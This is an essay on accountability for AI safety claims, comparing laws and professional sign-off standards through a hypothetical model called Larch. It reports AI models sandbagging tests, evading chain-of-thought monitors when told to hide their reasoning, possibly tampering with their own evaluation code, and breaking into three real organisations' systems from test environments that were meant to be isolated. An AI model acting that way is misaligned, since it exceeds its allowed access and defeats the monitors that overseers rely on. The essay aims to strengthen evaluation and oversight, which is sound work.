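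The committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises its plan for a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent verification, delay a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold.

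The ten gaps do not include the lack of a named person who answers for a safety claim. This is surprising because Britain has had the Senior Managers Regime in banking for ten years. The committee does recommend a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and Parliament could make a named manager responsible for that duty, as it did for banks.

The government has not gone that far either. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement under which developers are open about risks and independent experts can check how they manage them. For now, his government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with testing.

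### Larch under two sets of rules

Suppose Larch's developer were big enough for every rule to apply, and its 300 ransomware tests were really 30 requests in ten wordings each.

Many claims in a system card would fall outside these rules. The FRONTIER Act covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A ransomware attack on one small firm would not qualify, but software that spread through a hospital network might.

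Under SB 1047, the chief technology officer would have had to describe the tests behind the compliance statement and list the materials they had reviewed. Listing the test plan would have made it hard for the officer to deny knowing about the rewording, and the Attorney General could have asked why if the officer had left it out.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the compliance auditor might find nothing wrong if the developer's framework promised 300 test requests, because the developer sent 300. The verifier has the broader task of judging whether the safeguards are adequate. A good verifier would ask for the test plan, and the developer would have to hand it over. But if the verifier's staff accepted the spreadsheet, the lead partner would certify an inaccurate report, and no one at the developer would have signed the statement that the tests were independent.

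The table sets out who has to sign or take a defined role under each law or proposal.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outside the developer | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Lead auditor signs a yearly audit | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer signs a yearly statement; company designates senior personnel |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No signature | No signature; company describes its internal governance |
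| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit signature among the duties compared above | Company files details of its ownership and business |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Independent auditor checks the company yearly | Company files details of its ownership and business |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills; described here as of 2025 | State-approved certifiers and registered auditors | No officer's signature |
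| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the underlying law has applied since August 2025 | Outside assurance where appropriate | Company assigns defined responsibilities to board members and executives, without a signature |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill; lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Lead auditor signs a yearly audit; verifier's lead partner signs assessments and opinions | Points of contact only |
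| White House accord | Voluntary since September 2026 | External auditor | Executives signed the accord itself; board committee |
| UK committee report | Recommendations from November 2026 | Independent verification of safety claims | No named officer among the ten gaps |

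## How far the signatory must understand the methods

Neither California's SB 1047 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a standard for the signatory's own understanding. SB 1047 would have required an officer to list the materials behind the compliance statement, but an officer can list a test report without understanding it. The FRONTIER Act would have the verifier's lead partner certify that the verifier was qualified, but the partner would not have to show how much of the evidence they personally understood.

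Suppose Larch is the model from the first example, which took over none of forty test networks, and its developer wants to claim that it cannot take over a well-defended real one without expert help. Before the safety officer signs, the company could expect any of the following from her:

- **Knowing the process.** She knows that the team wrote a test plan, followed it and had someone review the report.
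- **Understanding the method.** She knows what the test measures, what it assumes and how it could give the wrong answer.
- **Being able to redo the work.** She could run the test herself, or examine the code and records closely enough to find an error that overturns the result.

### What each standard costs

The officer can check the files in an afternoon to see whether the team followed the process, and an investigator can later confirm that she did so. That is enough for some jobs, such as auditing whether a company kept to its own framework. QinetiQ's staff did not do even this much when they signed off the Nimrod safety case without opening the reports. But a team can follow the process even when the plan is bad. If the plan allows Larch one attempt per network, the process is complete after forty attempts, whether or not forty attempts could reveal anything.

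A signatory who could redo the work would catch far more errors, but hardly anyone could meet this standard for a whole model. The signatory would have to build test networks, judge biology exercises and examine training records. The people who can do one of these things well are often the testers, who would then be judging their own work. A company that insisted on this standard would end up with no signatory, or with one who exaggerated her competence. The standard is reasonable for specialists who sign individual sections.

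Understanding the method takes a senior officer several days for each release, and takes more time from the specialists who explain it to her. The effort can also create false confidence, because an officer who has picked up the vocabulary may believe she has checked the work. Her understanding is also hard to verify, because the files can show that she received a report but not that she understood it.

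Other professions have had to decide how much understanding a signature requires, and their wording differs in useful ways.

### Directors who had to read the accounts

In September 2007, the directors of Centro, an Australian group that owned shopping centres, approved accounts with serious errors. Centro Properties Group's accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion. The accounts of a related group, Centro Retail, misclassified another A$500 million. The markets regulator sued seven directors and the chief financial officer.

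*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, found that the directors had broken the law, although it described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody had accused them of dishonesty. Justice Middleton held that each director must have "read, understood and focussed upon" the contents of such documents before adopting them. He left any penalties to be decided later.

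Directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, and nobody expects them to have "infinite knowledge or ability". But each director must compare the accounts with what they already know about the company and ask questions if the two do not match, even on matters outside their own field. The Centro directors knew, or should have known, about the debts, and the accounting rule they needed was the simple one that a debt due within twelve months is generally a current liability.

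A chief executive at an AI company could fail in the same way. Suppose he hears testers complain in a meeting that they lost half their time to a broken server, and a week later he approves a document that calls the testing "extensive". He could notice the mismatch without any knowledge of cybersecurity.

The directors' lawyers argued that this duty would empty the country's boardrooms overnight. The judge disagreed, because directors are well paid and the position carries prestige. But the ruling depended on the accounting concepts being uncomplicated, whereas someone who carefully read a summary of a model's test results would not learn from it that the model had deliberately failed a test. The Centro standard is therefore a sensible minimum for executives and boards, but too low for the person who signs the technical conclusion.

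### Actuaries who use someone else's model

Actuaries faced a problem more like that person's when they had to price hurricane and earthquake insurance using models built by specialists in other fields. A model here is a simplified representation of the real world, such as a simulation of storm damage. The forty test networks are also a model, because they stand in for real companies' networks.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* has set the American profession's general rules for models since October 2020. Under the standard, an actuary who gives an opinion on a model should understand its "basic operations, important dependencies, and major sensitivities" (the inputs that change the answer most). The actuary should also understand the model's important known weaknesses, including any shortage of data or time that could make it unfit for its purpose.

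A looser rule applies when the model comes from a vendor or a colleague and the actuary cannot find out much about how it works. The actuary should then make "a reasonable attempt to have a basic understanding" of what the model was originally for, how it generally operates, what it is sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. The actuary should also disclose how far they relied on the model.

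The Actuarial Standards Board says that where actuaries prepare documentation, it should allow another actuary qualified in the same area to assess whether the work was reasonable. The signer does not have to be able to make that assessment. An AI company could likewise require records good enough for another specialist to repeat the test, and ask the safety officer only to understand it.

"Reasonable attempt" is open to interpretation. Actuaries share training and examinations, so a colleague can usually tell whether an attempt was reasonable. AI safety officers have no common training, so a company would have to decide in advance what its officers need to know.

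### Engineers in responsible charge

American engineers may seal only work for which they were in "responsible charge". NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template from the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering or surveying work". States add requirements about knowledge. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), says engineers must have "full professional knowledge of and control" over the work.

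Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, anyone who signs engineering documents must be able to answer questions from licensed engineers competent in the relevant field. The questions might cover the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of alternatives, and the answers must leave "little question" about the signer's technical knowledge. Signers must show that they knew enough to make the decisions, or to review and approve them, but they don't have to defend the decisions as if under cross-examination.

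AI companies could adopt this test directly. Before the safety officer signs, a specialist in the field who did not run the safety evaluation would question her about it, and the company would keep a record of her answers. This would help with the main practical weakness of requiring understanding, which is that a signature doesn't show whether the signatory understood the methods.

According to ethics training material from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT), the burden of proof is on the signer. Two or more professionals can also certify the same work if each notes under the seal which subject they are responsible for. This is the same arrangement as the signed sections for Larch, and it is already used for bridges and roads.

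Engineers are stricter about when the signatory must be involved. The National Society of Professional Engineers says in *Responsible Charge* (2017) that reviewing drawings after others have prepared them does not count as responsible charge without involvement in the design. California is a little more lenient because it accepts decisions that the engineer "reviewed and approved". A safety officer who first sees a test when it is finished would not meet the society's definition.

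The same problem arises with the AI model. Feakins and colleagues suggest that, before developing a new architecture, managers should consider whether it would improve the model's performance but make its reasoning harder to follow. An officer could object at that stage, but not once the model exists.

| Precedent | What the signer must do | Best use at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Centro | Read and understand the document, compare it with what they already know, and ask questions | Chief executive and board |
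| Actuarial standard | Understand what the model depends on and where it is weak; disclose reliance on a model they could not fully examine | Safety officer who signs the overall conclusion |
| Responsible charge | Control the work and be able to answer a specialist's questions about it | Specialists who sign their own sections |

The safety officer should also have to answer a specialist's questions, even though she does not control every test. Someone can realistically take responsible charge of a single test, but it may be impossible for anyone to take full responsible charge of a frontier model, because developers discover many of its abilities only after training.

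### The case that some ignorance is unavoidable

Even a diligent officer will believe many things she cannot check. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief, without having the expert's evidence or being able to understand it.

He adds that experts are in the same position as laypeople in much of their own work. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, then five groups examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. The experimenters could not have done the theoretical work that might follow, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

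Hardwig offers two ways to describe what such a team knows. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it, so that its members may say "we know" but not "I know". On the second description, the "we" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards could be accurate. But one person could still be answerable for the claim, because that does not require having done all the work.

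The signatory can trace where the reliance ends. Hardwig points out that a chain of people trusting each other is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind Larch's 300 ransomware requests ended in an assumption of independence that nobody had evidence for.

His argument also counts against partial understanding. He thinks a patient who has read a little about an illness should not make his own diagnosis, because an amateur's judgement is worse than an expert's. Asking the right questions exposes only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. An officer with three days of briefing might likewise reject a sound test for a bad reason, or approve a bad one because the answers were fluent.

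This is a serious objection to letting the officer replace the specialists' conclusion with her own, but a weaker one to letting her withhold her signature. She can be unconvinced that Larch is incapable of an attack without believing that it is capable of one. Hardwig accepts that laypeople may suspend belief when experts disagree, and may doubt an expert who is biased or under social pressure. Both situations are common in a company about to launch a product.

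Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about what a layperson can find out. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can learn whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, if someone closes their eyes while a stranger describes passing cars, they have some reason to believe him until they discover that he is blindfolded.

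A signatory can learn much of what she needs to know about a test without being able to run it herself. She does not need to know how to hack a network, for example, to find out whether the testers had the released model or how long they worked. She should therefore ask for specific facts, such as which version the testers used, rather than for another expert opinion on whether the test is reliable.

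Philosophers still disagree about how much this helps a layperson. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute for themselves, but doubts that his novice/expert problem is worth keeping. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's view that an expert's word gives the layperson no evidence for the claim itself. This disagreement matters less for sign-off than it seems, because the officer has to find out what the specialists were able to see whether or not their word counts as evidence.

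### Questions about a capability test

A capability test is meant to find out what a model can do, so the main danger is underestimating the model. The safety officer should first be able to explain how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. This includes which tools they gave it, how many attempts they allowed, whether they removed its tendency to refuse, and whether they trained it further for the task.

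If Larch fails to take over any of the forty test networks, the model may be weak or the testers may have allowed too few attempts. Suppose it has a one-in-fifty chance of taking over a network on each independent attempt. With one attempt on each network, the chance of no successes is 0.98^40, or about 45%. With ten attempts on each, it is 0.98^400, or about 0.03%. An attacker who can try a hundred times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

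A signatory who relies on the absence of a finding also has to know how much time the evaluators had. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release, but received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short period does not make SecureBio's findings wrong, but under the actuarial standard, a time limit that could materially affect the result is one of the things the actuary should understand.

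The officer should also know whether the testers had the version that the company will release. They often test an earlier version, which developers may then train further or give better tools. If Larch received two more weeks of training in programming after the network test, a failure on that test is weaker evidence about the product. A good answer identifies both versions, lists every change between them and explains why none of the changes could have increased the tested ability. A test of what the model can do should also normally run with the safeguards off, since otherwise a refusal may look like an inability.

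It is harder to establish whether the model recognised the test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately do worse (sandbagging). If Larch's written reasoning mentions a possible test on 30 of the 40 networks, a cautious signatory could ignore those results, leaving ten failures on ten networks. If the networks are a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such networks that Larch can take over then rises from about 7% to 26%.

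Ignoring the 30 cases where the model mentions the test is deliberately pessimistic, because a model can notice a test and still do its best. But counting only those cases as recognition may be too optimistic, since the model could notice without writing anything down. The officer should be able to say how the testers looked for signs of recognition, and whether the results differed when they made the test more realistic.

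The signatory should also know what result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the team decided this before running the test. If the testers say that one success in forty attempts would have led to stronger safeguards, she can ask why the threshold is one rather than five, and whether a near miss counts. If they say only that they would have weighed all the evidence together, any result might have been compatible with release.

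### Methods that their own makers doubt

Some questions have no good answer yet because the method itself has unresolved problems. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers read it, usually with the help of automated monitors, to catch models planning something they should not do.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI told it to. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

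OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and says it has seen no evidence that Astra conceals secret messages inside ordinary text. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called the method valuable but "fragile". The card for Astra now reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitoring works. OpenAI had also promised additional monitoring of the same kind, which is defensible as one layer of protection but does not solve the problem of a model writing down less of the relevant reasoning.

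OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases for Sol and 40 for Astra. The flags would halve even though behaviour had not improved. OpenAI's other tests make the first explanation more plausible. Before signing a statement that misbehaviour had halved, an officer would still need to know how much the flags depended on the models' written reasoning, and how many known cases the monitors missed for each model.

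Test recognition, which showed up unusually often in Anthropic's latest models, raises a similar difficulty. NPR quotes an open statement by OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" models when the models believe nobody is watching. The two problems also make each other worse, because developers often detect test recognition by reading the model's reasoning. As that reasoning becomes less revealing, a low count of recognised tests becomes weaker evidence.

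Other specialists are less pessimistic about test methods, which can be unreliable for one claim but useful for another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the tested settings, but that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce still regards test results as among the industry's best evidence about safety.

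### Whether to sign, and in what words

Under a strict reading of "full professional knowledge", an engineer would probably have to refuse to sign anything that depends on a doubtful method. But if every safety officer refused too, companies could go on releasing models without anyone signing off on the evidence. The actuarial approach is more practical because it allows limited understanding as long as the signatory discloses it.

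Disclosing doubts about a method is not enough when the conclusion has no other support. The officer can check for other support by leaving the method out of the argument. If the remaining evidence still supports the claim, she can sign it and state that she gave the method little weight. If it does not, she should refuse to sign the claim, however well the team carried out the work. She can still sign a narrower statement about what the tests found.

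The table gives possible wording for Larch, assuming its tests had produced these results.

| What the company would like to claim | What the officer could sign |
|---|---|
| Larch cannot take over a well-defended network | "Larch took over none of forty test networks in ten attempts each. We found no sign that it held back, but we could not rule this out." |
| Larch has no hidden harmful aims | "Our monitors found no reasoning about harmful aims in 5,000 tasks. When we told Larch to hide such reasoning, the monitors missed it in 12 of 50 trials." |
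| Larch behaves safely in ordinary use | "Larch followed its restrictions in all 200 scenarios. It mentioned a possible test in 70 of them, and we do not know how well the results predict its behaviour in use." |

"We found no sign" is honest only if the search could have found one. The second statement therefore includes the 12 misses, which show how good the monitors were at finding something the testers knew was there. "We could not rule this out" needs similar support, because it can become boilerplate. The officer should be able to name the check that would rule it out, or say that nobody has invented one.

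The statements the officer signs do not fully support what the company wants to do, and the chief executive should sign for the remaining uncertainty. The officer should not try to remove that uncertainty by writing "the risk is low" when she means that the available methods would not reveal a high risk.

When her statements lapse with a new version of Larch, she should also ask for the monitors to be rechecked, because OpenAI's results for Sol and Astra show that the same kind of monitoring can become less reliable from one model to the next.

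## Relying on specialists, contractors and AI systems

When the safety officer at Larch's developer signs a statement that the model took over none of forty test networks, she is mostly repeating what others have told her. An engineer picked the version to test, a contractor built the networks, a test author ran the attempts, and an AI model read the logs and counted the successes. Accepting such work without redoing it is called reliance. Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and the officer can't find out where hers ends unless someone has recorded each link.

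| Premise | Who did the work | What they attest | What someone else checked | What the officer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers used the release version | Engineer | Both versions have the same identifier | The officer compared the two records | That the records are genuine |
| The networks are easier to attack than real ones | Contractor | All forty lack the defences listed in the contract | A security specialist examined five | That the other 35 are similar |
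| Larch stayed inside the networks | Contractor | The networks had no connection to the internet | Nobody | The whole statement |
| The testers drew out Larch's full ability | Test author | Ten attempts per network, with full tools and refusals removed | A colleague read the logs for four networks | That the other logs show the same effort |
| No attempt succeeded | AI model; the test author answers for it | The 400 logs contain no success | The test author reread 40 logs | That the model missed nothing in the other 360 |

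The third premise affects the result as well as the safety of the test. If Larch spent an attempt attacking something on the open internet, the log would show a failure on the test network, and Larch would look weaker than it is.

### Five premises at 95%

Suppose the officer thinks each premise is 95% likely to hold. If they hold or fail independently, the chance that all five hold is:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

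The premises are probably not independent, because a contractor who was careless about the defences may also have been careless about the internet connection. But the chance that at least one premise fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5 × 5% = 25%. The probability that all five hold is therefore at least 75%, however they are related. It could be as high as 95%, but only if all five fail together or not at all.

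| Number of premises, each 95% likely | All hold, if independent | All hold, at the very least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

An officer who has five assurances, each at 95% confidence, can't simply tell the chief executive that she is 95% confident in all five together. She would need 99% confidence in each to say that without assuming anything about how the assurances are related.

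These figures are the chance that the argument holds, which is different from the chance that Larch is safe. Larch may be harmless even if the test was worthless. The inputs are also guesses, so the calculation is more useful for finding the weakest premise than for producing a number to publish. If the officer puts the unchecked premise about the internet at 50%, the chance that all five premises hold, assuming independence, falls to 41%. Raising the other four to 99% would bring it only to 48%, while checking the internet premise and raising it to 95% would bring it back to 77%.

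### Certificates from below

Executives who certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley rely on far more people than Larch's officer does. Many collect certificates from subordinates, called sub-certifications, that each cover part of the accounts. Lynn (2022), a lawyer, points out in *One More Anniversary* that neither the Act nor the regulator's rules requires sub-certifications, and that the regulator has given no substantive guidance on how to use them.

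The certificates work best when they are narrow. The consultancy Deloitte recommends having people certify individual processes and controls, and confirm that the written descriptions include every change up to the end of the quarter. Under this approach, an AI company's contractor would certify that the network settings on the day of the test matched an attached diagram, rather than that "the environment was sound".

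But sub-certifications also protect the person at the top. Lynn notes that it is harder to prove an executive knew a report was false if subordinates had assured them in writing that it was true. An executive might therefore collect sub-certifications just to have them. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, says some executives think a stack of them is all they need before signing. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that responsibility may end up with someone else, or that nobody will know who is responsible.

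A certificate is also weak evidence if its signer has an interest in the answer. In November 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission charged John Stumpf, the former chief executive of the bank Wells Fargo, and Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of its Community Bank division. According to the law firm Cooley's blog, Cooley PubCo (2020), the regulator alleged that they had misled investors about the division's success and had signed misleading certifications and sub-certifications. Stumpf settled for $2.5 million, while Tolstedt had not settled by then. A test author who certifies that their own test was realistic is in a similar position to Tolstedt, whose own division's figures were in dispute.

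Requiring certificates can also raise or lower the effort people put into their work. In an experiment reported in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality* (Vance, 2010), subordinates on poor terms with their manager put more effort into an accounting estimate when they had to certify it, but those on good terms put in less, perhaps because they took the form as a sign of distrust. This is only one experiment about accounting, but research teams that work closely together should probably not assume that more forms will make people more careful.

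Lowe, Pope and Samuels, in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, raise the related worry that sub-certification may make employees less willing to report a fraud. The managers who sign sub-certifications are often the people who know about the fraud, and an employee whose boss has falsely certified that all is well may feel that it is now the boss's problem.

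Lynn lists questions for companies to ask about their own process, including whether people take the necessary steps before signing and what happens when someone refuses. An AI company should decide what happens after a refusal before it hires a contractor. If the contractor won't certify that a network is sealed, the test shouldn't start.

### The Canadian mining rule

Canadian mining companies have less freedom to decide who signs what. Bre-X, a Canadian company that claimed to have found an enormous gold deposit in Indonesia, collapsed in 1997 after someone was found to have added gold to its rock samples. According to OHS Insider's *National Instrument 43-101*, regulators responded by creating the role of "qualified person", a gatekeeper for the technical information that mining companies publish.

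The rule's text is in the Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2024). A qualified person is an engineer or geoscientist with a suitable degree, at least five years' experience, experience relevant to the project, and membership of a professional body that can expel them. A technical report may have several. Each signs a certificate that gives:

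- the sections of the report they answer for;
- their qualifications, their past involvement with the property and whether they are independent of the company;
- when they last inspected the property, and for how long;
- a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, their part contains everything needed to keep the report from being misleading.

Qualified persons may not disclaim responsibility for their own sections, with a few exceptions. The Manitoba Securities Commission's *Form 43-101F1 Technical Report* lets them disclaim responsibility for legal, political, environmental and tax matters if they state the source, how far they relied on it and which parts of the report it affects. They may also disclaim an outside expert's valuation of gemstones, or of commodities without a public price, but must explain why it was reasonable to rely on that expert and what they did to verify the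 information.

A geologist can disclaim responsibility for a lawyer's opinion about who owns the land, but not for the drilling results, even if another company drilled the holes years ago. She doesn't have to redrill them, but the report must describe how she verified the data, what limited the checks, and why any data went unverified. At least one qualified person normally has to visit the site before the company files the report, and the company must keep the underlying records for seven years.

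If the report turns out to be wrong, investors may be able to sue the qualified person. Gosson (2007), in *Preparing content of a technical report*, explains that a reasonable investigation is a defence, and that courts consider professional standards when deciding what was reasonable. He thought it unreasonable to take the mining company's word on who owned a property. Regulators revised the rule in 2011, and the current form does allow a disclaimer for legal information that comes from the company itself.

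People often get these parts of the rule wrong. PGO (2023), which regulates geoscientists in Ontario, lists reliance on other experts first and data verification second among the top five areas of non-compliance. The law firm Cassels reminds companies that the rule forbids boilerplate saying that the qualified person "accepts no responsibility of whatever nature to third parties".

The rule may become stricter. FCAA's *Proposed Form 43-101F1 Technical Report* (2025), from Saskatchewan's regulator, would forbid reliance on unqualified people except on legal, political, environmental and tax matters. Regulators were still working with the existing rule in May 2026, when CSA's *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026) suggested a minor change to it.

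AI has no professional body that could expel a careless evaluator, so a "qualified person" for AI would carry less weight. But any developer could adopt the limit on disclaimers now. Larch's officer could say that she relied on a lawyer about whether a test breaks computer-crime law. She could not disclaim responsibility for the contractor's test networks, because her claim is about what happened on them. The equivalent of the site visit would be for someone from the developer to log in to the contractor's environment and look at how it is set up.

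### The isolated tests that were online

Anthropic learned in July 2026 that nobody had properly inspected the test environments supplied by an outside partner, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests, in each of which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

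Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It does not say which of them was supposed to check. Both could have done so:

- Either company could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began.
- Either could have watched the logs while the tests ran, which Anthropic says would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.
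- Either could have read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. In all four runs that reached one of the organisations, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real.

Nobody else raised the alarm either. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and found all three the next day. The false premise had gone unnoticed for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check.

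Routine spot checks would probably not have found it, because the break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment would have been a much easier and more direct test of the premise. A single failed connection would not prove isolation, because there may be other routes. That is why Anthropic now writes of validating "all internet access paths".

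The July review also rested on the untested assumption that it covered every relevant session. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, citing Reuters, reports that on September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early prototype of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it only after examining sessions that the first review had left out. Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. A signatory who receives a clean result should therefore ask for the list of what the reviewers searched and compare it with a list of everything that ran.

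Most of this account comes from Anthropic, one of the two companies involved. The other, Irregular, told Axios that its own investigation was still under way (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing so much detail and for "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". That attitude is good for repairing a process, but it doesn't establish who has to check the connection next time. Two short signed statements would settle this. In one, an engineer at the contractor would confirm that they had tried to reach the internet from every machine the model could use, and list the routes they tried. In the other, the developer's test lead would confirm that they had repeated the check on the day of the test.

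### When the contributor is an AI system

The AI model that counted Larch's successes needs an entry in the record, but it cannot be answerable for its work. It can explain its verdict when asked, but the explanation may not give the real reason, and the model has no job, licence or money to lose. Canadian mining guidance, as Gosson describes it, requires a qualified person who uses an unqualified person's work to take responsibility for it and do whatever is needed to make sure it is sound. The person who answers for an AI system's work should have the same duty. They should not be able to disclaim responsibility for that work, because grading a safety test is a central part of the evidence.

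Suppose Larch's developer repeats its ransomware test with 10,000 separately written requests, and an AI model grades the replies and finds no failures. If the grading were perfect, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%. Two engineers then reread 100 replies at random and also find no failures. By itself, their check can't rule out missed failures in up to 3% of the replies, or almost 300. The original test, with only 300 requests, would have supported a stronger claim if the requests had been independent and people had graded the replies.

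The engineers would learn more by planting failures. They add 50 replies containing working ransomware, and the grader catches 47. They can then be 95% confident that the grader misses at most 15% of failures like these. Allowing for those misses raises the upper bound on Larch's failure rate only slightly, to about 0.035%. This result depends on two bounds that could each be wrong 5% of the time, so confidence in it may be as low as 90%.

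The weak point is the phrase "failures like these". If Larch writes ransomware in a style that none of the 50 examples used, the grader may miss every case. This is more likely when the grader is Larch itself or a closely related model, because the two may share blind spots. The engineers should write some of the planted failures in unusual styles, and the record should state how the grader is related to the model under test.

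Evaluation code written by an AI system needs a different check. A scoring mistake can record every success as a failure, and a result of "none of forty" looks the same whether Larch failed or the scoring was broken. Before the test, someone should run a known successful attack on each network through the code and confirm that the code counts each one as a success. A person should also read the part of the code that decides the score.

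If the tested model helped to write the code, another reason for care is that it could have tampered with its own test. GPT-6 Astra can underperform unnoticed when told to. This doesn't show that a model would tamper with its own test unprompted, but a developer can avoid that risk by having a different model or a person write the code.

AI systems also help measure their developers' progress. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. The figures could still be right, and a model might understate its role as easily as exaggerate it.

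Before relying on such an index, a signatory should find out whether the same model, with the same instructions, rated both periods. If the August rater gave February's work 8% and the original rater gave it 1%, seven percentage points of the increase would come from the change of rater. She should also have people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and report how often they disagreed with the model. These checks matter for safety claims because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on how much AI speeds up its work.

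The last risk is that an AI system drafting part of a safety case puts a reference to a real test report next to a sentence the report doesn't support. Raftari calls this "source laundering", because readers can mistake a nearby reference for verification. He recommends tracing each claim to its source separately, and keeping what someone observed apart from how they interpreted it. The signatory doesn't have to do all the tracing herself, but a named person should do it and record any sentence for which they found no support.

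The developer should also keep the exact version of any model it used, the instructions it gave and the answers it received. Companies change and retire models quickly, so an investigator may be unable to repeat the grading a year later. For the ransomware test, the safety officer could then sign an entry like this:

"An earlier version of Larch graded all 10,000 replies and reported no failures. It caught 47 of 50 failures we planted. Two engineers reread 100 of the replies it had passed and found no mistakes. We do not know how well it recognises kinds of ransomware we did not plant. The test author is accountable for the grading."

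## Independent review before signature

Larch's safety officer now has a draft claim, signed sections and a record of what she is taking on trust. Everyone who produced them works for the developer or its contractors, and most want the launch to go ahead. Before she signs, someone who had no part in the work should try to show that the claim is wrong.

Outside reviewers have examined several AI safety documents since 2025. They found weaknesses, but usually after the company had released the model.

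### The steps of a review

1. Set the scope. The developer states which decision the claim supports, and both sides agree on what the reviewer will examine.
2. Secure access. They settle in writing what the reviewer may see, whom the reviewer may question and what the reviewer may publish. After the work has started, the reviewer has much less bargaining power.
3. Challenge the argument. The reviewer looks for ways the claim could be false even if every test result is right.
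4. Record disagreements. The reviewer writes down each objection and how serious it is before hearing the developer's answer.
5. Respond. The developer supplies evidence, changes the claim or explains why it disagrees, and the reviewer notes whether that settles the objection.
6. Decide. The signatory reads the objections that remain open, then signs, asks for a narrower claim or refuses. The chief executive receives the same list before deciding on the release.

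For Larch's ransomware claim, the record might look like this:

| Objection | Severity | Developer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 requests are 30 requests in ten wordings each, so the bound is nearer 9.5% than 1% | Critical | Writes 270 new requests and repeats the test | Closed if the safeguards never fail |
| Both graders helped to build the filter | Significant | Brings in two graders from another team | Closed once they have regraded the replies |
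| Unskilled users can copy a request that worked for someone else | Significant | Disagrees, because the claim excludes skilled attackers | Open; goes to the safety officer and the chief executive |

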